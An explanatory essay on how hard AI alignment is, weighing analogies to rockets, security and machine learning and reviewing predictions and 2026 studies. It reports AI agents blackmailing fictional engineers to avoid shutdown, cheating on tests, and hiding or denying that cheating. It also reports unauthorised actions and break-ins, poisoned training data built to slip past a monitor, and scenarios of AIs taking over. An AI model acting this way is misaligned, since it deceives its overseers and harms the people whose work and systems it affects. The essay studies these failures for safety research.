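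Yudkowsky also likes to compare AI alignment with computer security, where he gave his imagined team of novices almost no chance. Pope thinks this is a poor guide to training an AI to have good values. Security engineers face attackers who study each defence, so one that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none. A training method that produces good values 99 percent of the time doesn't become less effective with use, because there is no attacker in the training process looking for its flaws.

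Pope grants that some users try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an intelligent opponent. He thinks no method could withstand every possible attack, so researchers should aim never to create such an AI. But developers need to know whether they have succeeded. An AI with bad goals might behave well during tests in order to pass them, and testing it would then resemble computer security after all.

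Security engineers also have decisive tests, which alignment researchers mostly lack. Someone who breaks a code can prove it by reading the message. Pope contrasts this with Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to reward an AI when people's faces, voices and body language show that they are happy. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained this way would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but also doubts Yudkowsky's objection, which relies on untested beliefs about how rewards shape an AI's goals. Without a decisive test, either Hibbard or Yudkowsky could stay wrong for a long time.

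Even when researchers can run an experiment, they often disagree about what it means. Some people worried that a self-reinforcing pattern could arise inside a neural network during training and take control of it. One person built a small mathematical example in which this happened. About two and a half years later, someone else increased the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000 and got very different results, which were weak evidence that larger networks are less prone to the problem. A thousand dimensions is still tiny compared with a real network, and people drew different conclusions from the results.

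Pope would rather compare alignment with the rest of machine learning, which tolerates changes that would ruin a rocket:

- Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. Swapping a rocket's fuel tank with a fin would destroy it.
- They can train copies of a model on different tasks, add the changes together, and get one model that does several of the tasks well.
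- They can join parts of two separately trained models without further training.
- Larger models usually learn faster and cope better with unusual inputs.
- Developers can double the size of a model or its training data, change nothing else, and usually get something that works.

This is good evidence against assuming that a neural network is as fragile as a rocket. It is weaker evidence about the goals an AI will have, because researchers usually judge changes such as swapping two layers by average test scores. If a swap changed a model's behaviour only in the one case in a million where the model could escape human control, the average score would hardly move.

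Pope also lists 11 ambitious attempts to improve on standard methods, such as letting networks edit themselves or using simulated evolution to design them, and says that most don't work very well. Most new ideas in machine learning therefore fail, as Yudkowsky says they do in science generally, but the failures have minor consequences. Pope says the ideas that do work are usually compatible with existing alignment techniques, so he expects developers to face ordinary engineering problems when they adapt those techniques to new systems.

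The first-of-a-kind chemical plants RAND studied fall between rockets and machine learning. Adding untested steps lowered a plant's output, but adding proven steps didn't. A developer who makes a larger version of an existing AI and trains it in the usual way is like a firm whose plant had few untested steps. If the plan also relies on one AI to supervise a smarter one, and on a new tool to read the smarter one's internal workings, the developer is more like the firms whose plants ran badly. But those firms could usually spend several years fixing a plant after it opened.

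### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment combines the worst features of several difficult kinds of engineering. A superintelligence, like a space probe, would be out of reach once something had gone wrong. It could also run out of control faster than its operators could react, as a nuclear reactor can. And as in computer security, an intelligent opponent might search for the one case the designers had missed.

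Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of retries the central difficulty. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their book's distinction between two periods. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After that point, it could do both. Developers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. The first time they find out whether the methods work there is the "first critical try".

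In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives the Maginot Line as an example from war. France began building these border forts in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its commanders expected an invading army to take at least three days to get through, giving French troops time to arrive. In 1940 the Germans got through quickly, and France had no second chance to build the line. Yudkowsky thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that France could retry the war because it had fought many battles before, just as a shoe company can go bankrupt only once even if it can redesign a shoe many times.

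One reader pointed out that Germany had only one try too, and its plan worked. So a lack of retries doesn't show that the first try will probably fail. Joe Carlsmith makes the same point in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* with a bottle of water. Taking a sip is a critical try, because someone who drinks a deadly poison can't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the water almost certainly isn't poisoned.

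Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as when astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969. They do this by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. Two months before that landing, another Apollo crew flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and returned. Whether this approach works for alignment depends heavily on how closely the safe practice situations resemble the dangerous one.

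Paul Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky's defenders call this a caricature. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he doubts whether they will gather enough. He argued that some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its developers, won't appear until an AI is very capable. If this deception first appears at the same stage as a typical problem, about half of all the problems will appear even later.

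A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are ten independent problems, developers fix every problem that shows up early, and each of the rest has a 20 percent chance of proving fatal:

| Problems that show up early | Chance of surviving the first critical try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 9 | 80% |

Most pessimists and optimists could agree on everything in this example except the number in the first column. If developers misunderstand some of the early problems and fix only the symptoms, the chances are worse than those in the table. The chances are better if weak AIs make clumsy attempts at deception, because people can then study deception before any AI is good at it.

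Barnett and colleagues deny a sharp line between the two periods. They run a company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they aren't neutral about this. They point out that many things lie between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI passes through a similar stage, it will be able to resist people only in some situations, and people can find and correct problems before everything is at stake. They add that cars and aeroplanes became safer this way, and that developers have already made language models far more controllable by releasing them and correcting what went wrong.

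In an appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons that people try to enslave while they are young. Once grown, the dragons will roast their masters, whether they grew up slowly or quickly. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether a slow childhood would make dragons safer, because dragons don't exist. This complaint is reasonable, but their own examples have limits too. A faulty car can't hide its fault from the people testing it, and car makers could keep correcting their designs after a fatal crash.

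Yudkowsky's 2026 essay discusses the idea that gradual change gives people time to adjust. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but France still couldn't learn from the first battalions in time to rebuild its defences. A reader suggested treating this as a question of control, in which people stay safe as long as they can correct errors faster than the errors grow. Suppose developers need six months to understand and fix a new kind of failure. They could do this ten times if AI took five years to pass through the intermediate stage, but not even once if it took four months, though the change is gradual in both cases.

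Carlsmith argues that people may also be able to avoid some critical tries altogether. He looks for the first moment at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four ways this could happen:

| What the AIs could do | How people might prevent that situation |
|---|---|
| One AI takes over alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs take over together | Stop them coordinating, and rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
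| Many AIs seize power separately within a short time | Very hard to prevent, since they don't need to coordinate |
| Many AIs seize power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

He thinks it is plausible that no single AI will ever be able to take over, and he thinks this outcome is worth working towards. The second and third situations are harder to avoid, because people may need powerful AIs to defend them against other powerful AIs. The comparison with a single rocket launch will be more convincing to someone who expects one system to become dominant very quickly than to someone who expects many systems of similar strength.

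### How the choice of class changes the forecast

The fields differ in how much people can learn before the real attempt, whether they can retry, whether they can recognise success, and who made the estimates:

| Field | Feedback beforehand | Retries | Clear measure of success | Who made the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and probes | Good for parts, limited for the whole flight | For the programme, but not for a lost craft | Yes | Mostly builders |
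| Computer security | Good, if skilled people attack the system | Usually | For a break-in, but not for safety | Mostly builders |
| Machine learning | Fast and cheap | Yes | For test scores | Builders and outside theorists |
| First-of-a-kind plants | Partial, from pilot plants | Slow and expensive | Yes | Builders |
| Alignment of current AI | Fast and cheap | Usually | Partly | Developers and critics |
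| Alignment of a superintelligence | Only from weaker AI | Possibly none | Poor | Developers and critics |

Current alignment work looks most like machine learning, while aligning a superintelligence shares its worst features with space probes and security. No class of engineering problem matches alignment on all four features. Someone who compares alignment to machine learning because feedback is easy to get has to assume that this feedback will still be informative when the AI is much more capable, and someone who compares it to space probes has to assume that it won't be.

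Suppose a developer estimates that the research needed to align its next system will cost $1 billion. The records of other fields give very different corrections:

| Reference class | Predicted average cost |
|---|---|
| Solar power projects | $1.01 billion |
| Aerospace projects | $1.6 billion |
| IT projects | $1.73 billion |
| RAND's plants, estimated during research | At least $2.04 billion |

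These figures apply to an estimate from someone who wants to go ahead with the project. If a sceptical outsider had made the $1 billion estimate and been as wrong as the average solar modeller, the research would cost about $260 million. Solar power is an extreme case, but it shows that the direction of the correction can depend on who made the estimate.

None of these costs gives the probability that the research will succeed, and a forecaster has to rely much more on judgment to estimate it. Suppose she thinks alignment has a 90 percent chance of success if it resembles ordinary machine learning, 50 percent if it resembles the first flight of a new rocket, and 5 percent if it resembles a security system built by novices. If she gives the three classes equal weight, her estimate is 48 percent. Without any new evidence about alignment, she could raise it to 78 percent by putting 80 percent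 of the weight on machine learning and splitting the rest equally, or lower it to 18 percent by putting 80 percent on security instead.

One reader of Pope's reply called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and thought Yudkowsky should have said which skill he had in mind. The skill could be making AI more capable, or making it do what people want. Machine learning has a long record of success at the first, but we can't tell from that record how often people succeed at the second.

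## How hard alignment has proved so far, compared with predictions

Alignment has a short record, so forecasters don't have to rely entirely on evidence from other engineering problems, such as dams and solar panels. Several people published predictions about alignment before today's AI systems existed. Researchers have since measured how those systems behave and how much training changes them, and some results surprised the researchers themselves.

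### Predictions from 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that building AI with general human-level ability would, by default, kill everyone. Christiano replied a week later, agreeing with about half of the list and disputing most of the rest. About four years later, a reader from outside the field reassessed the list in light of the AI systems of 2026. This reviewer still agreed with most of the list but concluded that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's. Other readers disputed much of this assessment.

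Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to solve the problems people want solved will also be able to solve problems they would rather it didn't, just as nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. The reviewer scored this as wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular jobs, and an AI that practises programming improves at programming much faster than at anything else. Developers could therefore train an AI for useful safety work, such as catching other AIs that cheat, before it became good at anything catastrophic.

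A critic answered that extra practice gives an AI only a small lead in one subject, and that each new generation improves at nearly everything. The critic also said that companies mostly use this practice to make AI better at programming and AI research, the abilities that worry safety researchers most. Another reader leaned towards the reviewer's view, having moved their forecast for advanced AI slightly later because the first reasoning models generalised so little from the tasks they practised.

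Christiano predicted in his reply that developers would train AI on huge numbers of short tasks, and that AI would speed up research by working closely with people long before it could handle a whole project alone. The reviewer thought this described 2026 very well. The prediction has fit less well since October, when an AI produced the proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Christiano's forecast of the speed of AI progress was worse than Yudkowsky's. He gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both men's views of AI progress equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, though this is only weak evidence about how hard AI is to align.

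Yudkowsky also expected many alignment problems to appear together after a sharp gain in ability. The reviewer had seen only gradual gains so far, even though AI companies already relied heavily on AI in their own research. Another reader thought this proved little, because the danger could stay near zero for many versions and then rise steeply while ability grew steadily. In this reader's example, every model up to GPT-6 seems harmless, and then GPT-6.2 fakes its test results until its developer deploys it internally.

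OpenAI released a real GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it had the lowest cheating rate of 20 models in a public comparison. An honest model and a model that faked its tests would both score well, so the score won't reassure someone who takes the illustration seriously, but it isn't evidence of faking either.

The list also included the argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The reviewer noted that today's AI agents can follow this reasoning but still accept new instructions halfway through a job without resisting. The only published counterexample the reviewer could recall was an Anthropic experiment from late 2024 that relied on an artificial set-up. There is at least one other, also artificial, in which AI models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.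 Other readers thought it was too early to judge this prediction, because they expect AIs to pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable.

In September 2022 Yudkowsky set up a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet against it until the price implied a 25 percent chance. The deadline is weeks away, but even a clear "no" could mean either that people had failed to understand the models or that the models contain nothing very strange, which would be good news.

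Few of the other points on the list can be scored this way. The reviewer complained that Yudkowsky limits them to "sufficiently powerful" AI without saying how powerful that is. Yudkowsky usually answers that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The reviewer replied that other people had predicted AI's path quite well and might simply understand AI better. A commenter thought this overstated how accurate anyone's predictions had been, including Christiano's.

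The record so far is mainly useful for judging people who made near-term predictions. It gives some reason to trust Christiano's picture of how AI would develop, but it can't show whether Yudkowsky's estimate for superintelligence is too pessimistic, because he has made few claims that present systems could contradict.

### A fix that carried over

The blackmail comes from tests in which an AI works as an agent in a made-up company. It has a strong goal, learns that the company is about to shut it down, and finds emails revealing that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in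 tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

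The obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of good responses to situations like those in the test, helped surprisingly little. In the most efficient training, a person rather than the AI faced a dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gave careful advice. Learning to advise people also changed what the model did when it had to act by itself.

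Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated assessment with situations unlike those in the original test. The model trained on advice misbehaved least, and training on near copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these new situations. Anthropic saw something similar in models it released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved in both models.

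The cause also turned out to be fairly ordinary. The team concluded that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of plain chat, so a model acting as an agent fell back on how AIs behave in the stories it had read. They favoured this explanation over the possibility that some part of training was rewarding bad behaviour. In another experiment, training on new stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

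This result was easier to get than the team had reason to expect, but it depended on having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent, barely lower than with no extra training. The researchers don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they say that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved.

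AI has also started to find such fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults, including deception and flattery. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the scores to improve it. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

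The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on, which is a direct but modest test of whether fixes carry over to bigger models. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and they distinguish these from tasks where people would struggle to judge whether a fix had worked. Their result therefore supports the optimists' claim that alignment resembles the rest of machine learning, but only for the part of alignment where that claim was already most plausible.

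Researchers disagree about whether it has become easier to understand what happens inside a model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that much of the field, himself included, was wrong to believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same artificial neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model had an obvious meaning, but 99 to 100 percent did after ordinary design changes that kept the model's size and training data the same. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that specialises in such research, calls his claim a working hypothesis.

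A year earlier, in December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were giving up the ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and turning to more immediate safety problems. If Cammarata is right, they gave up on an approach that was about to become much easier. Even then, knowing what most neurons respond to would not be enough to know what a model will do.

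### Training that spreads too far or not far enough

Other surprises made alignment look harder. In 2025 several groups found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave more broadly. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and adds that harmless-looking data, such as biographical facts, can have the same effect. Developers screen training data for harmful content, so they might miss data like this.

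As a stress test, Balcells Obeso and colleagues told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor like those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Training on stories can evidently worsen a model's alignment as well as improve it. However, the test favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences.

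Good behaviour doesn't always spread as readily. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If bad habits spread from narrow training and good ones did not, that would be evidence that surprises in alignment are mostly obstacles. But good behaviour did spread in the advice experiment. The first remedy in that experiment generalised poorly, though, like the training Lindsey describes, so the two Anthropic teams agree more than it first appears.

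The most common fault in current models is probably cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding assistant may delete a failing test. Yudkowsky wrote in his list that nobody knew how to make an AI aim at real things in the world instead of signs of success, such as a passed test. One reader of the 2026 review considered this refuted because today's models delete tests less often than earlier ones did. Another objected that current models still often aim to look successful, and that nobody can reliably choose what a model will aim at.

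The AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
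| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up disk space. It deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Both sides can use this table. The low rates at the top suggest that developers can remove most of the cheating, at least in situations like these, and Google's own models range from 8 to 63 percent. But companies have released models that cheat in half of their runs, so even if a fix exists, some developers may not use it. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean eight cheats in a thousand jobs like those tested.

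Cheating also turned out to be more common than earlier audits had found. One audit of AI agents' attempts at computer security exercises found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records, and another found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models try 23 such exercises and checked each attempt individually. The models had cheated in 37.1 percent of their successes, for example by looking up published solutions. On average they passed 41.5 percent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

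Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. With the strictest warning, cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 percent of attempts. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more after a warning. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web to probing the test system, which an audit for web searches alone might have missed. Security exercises reward people for finding a way round the rules, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for office work.

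Agents also copy one another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When nobody had submitted any work yet, 33 percent of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. Testing these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a group.

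The British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks in the summer of 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from the two companies took unauthorised actions on the internet in another of the institute's tests.

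Anthropic had found three incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests run by an outside company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models but had failed to fix them, so the incidents are poor evidence about unknown unknowns. They do weaken the optimists' argument that developers will correct in time whatever faults they find.

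### How hard researchers think the problem is

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, described three scenarios without giving them probabilities. In the optimistic one, the methods of the time, or modest extensions of them, are nearly enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control an AI much more capable than themselves or choose its values, so nobody should build one. The company planned its research so that some of it would be useful in each case.

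Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, later drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and flying to the Moon, to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The scale makes disagreements easier to state, because two people can accept the same evidence and still place alignment at different points on it.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but worries about future ones. If alignment only requires training away faults that are easy to detect, he places it at the trivial or steam-engine end of the scale and doesn't expect developers to fail. He is much less sure that future faults will be easy to detect. About eight months after he wrote this, Anthropic reported the break-ins, which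 were easy enough to recognise once somebody looked.

One critic thought Hubinger was too hopeful even about the steam engine. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, after others had made steam pumps for decades. He left out brakes because pumps don't need them, and he is said to have driven into a wall. The critic argued that an easy problem can still be fatal if there is no chance to recover from the first serious mistake, or if companies race each other and skip the easy work. A reader objected that this assumes an all-powerful AI with alien values will suddenly appear, which the reader considered less than 0.001 percent likely within ten years.

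In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and more than half rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI. They answered before all the experiments described here. Their ratings also don't show whether alignment is harder than expected, because someone can rate a problem as very hard and still overestimate its difficulty.

### Whether the results carry over

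Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept every measurement above, because all of the measurements concern AI systems that people can still test, switch off and retrain. They disagree about whether the same methods will work on far more capable systems, where developers may get only one critical try.

The reviewer of Yudkowsky's list argued that methods developed for one model only have to work on the next, which can then help improve them for the one after, so they never have to work directly on a superintelligence. Critics replied that each step also makes the AI better at noticing tests and hiding its faults. One reader thought Anthropic's reports showed the company becoming less confident over time that its models were aligned, even though nobody had yet built an AI that could improve itself without human help.

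Some evidence supports this worry. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This is one reason his team now concentrates on tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

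A good result today is evidence that alignment is easy only to the extent that it would be less likely if alignment were hard. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superintelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to align. She expects fixes like the advice training to succeed on current models 90 percent of the time if it is easy and 60 percent of the time if it is hard. After seeing one succeed, she should put the chance that it is easy at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If she thinks current models would respond equally well in both cases, she should stay at 50 percent. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, warning that the most pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until somebody built very powerful AI.

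Results that the two sides expect with different probabilities are more useful. Some of these are possible well before superintelligence:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A fix developed on one model keeps working, unchanged, on models several generations later | Easier |
| A fault that developers trained away returns in a more capable model | Harder |
| Inspectors who look inside a model reliably find faults that others planted there and ordinary tests missed | Easier |
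| Models behave well in tests and worse when they believe nobody is checking | Harder |
| Models become more cautious about harmful shortcuts as they become more capable, with no extra training | Easier |

Anthropic has some evidence on the first two. Kutasov and colleagues say that the company applied their methods to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, though they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. A few months later, the British institute caught Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the live internet. The incident shows that a newer and more capable model could still do harm in a situation the blackmail tests didn't cover. It doesn't show that the fix had stopped working, because the fault was different from blackmail and the institute was testing the model without its usual security safeguards.
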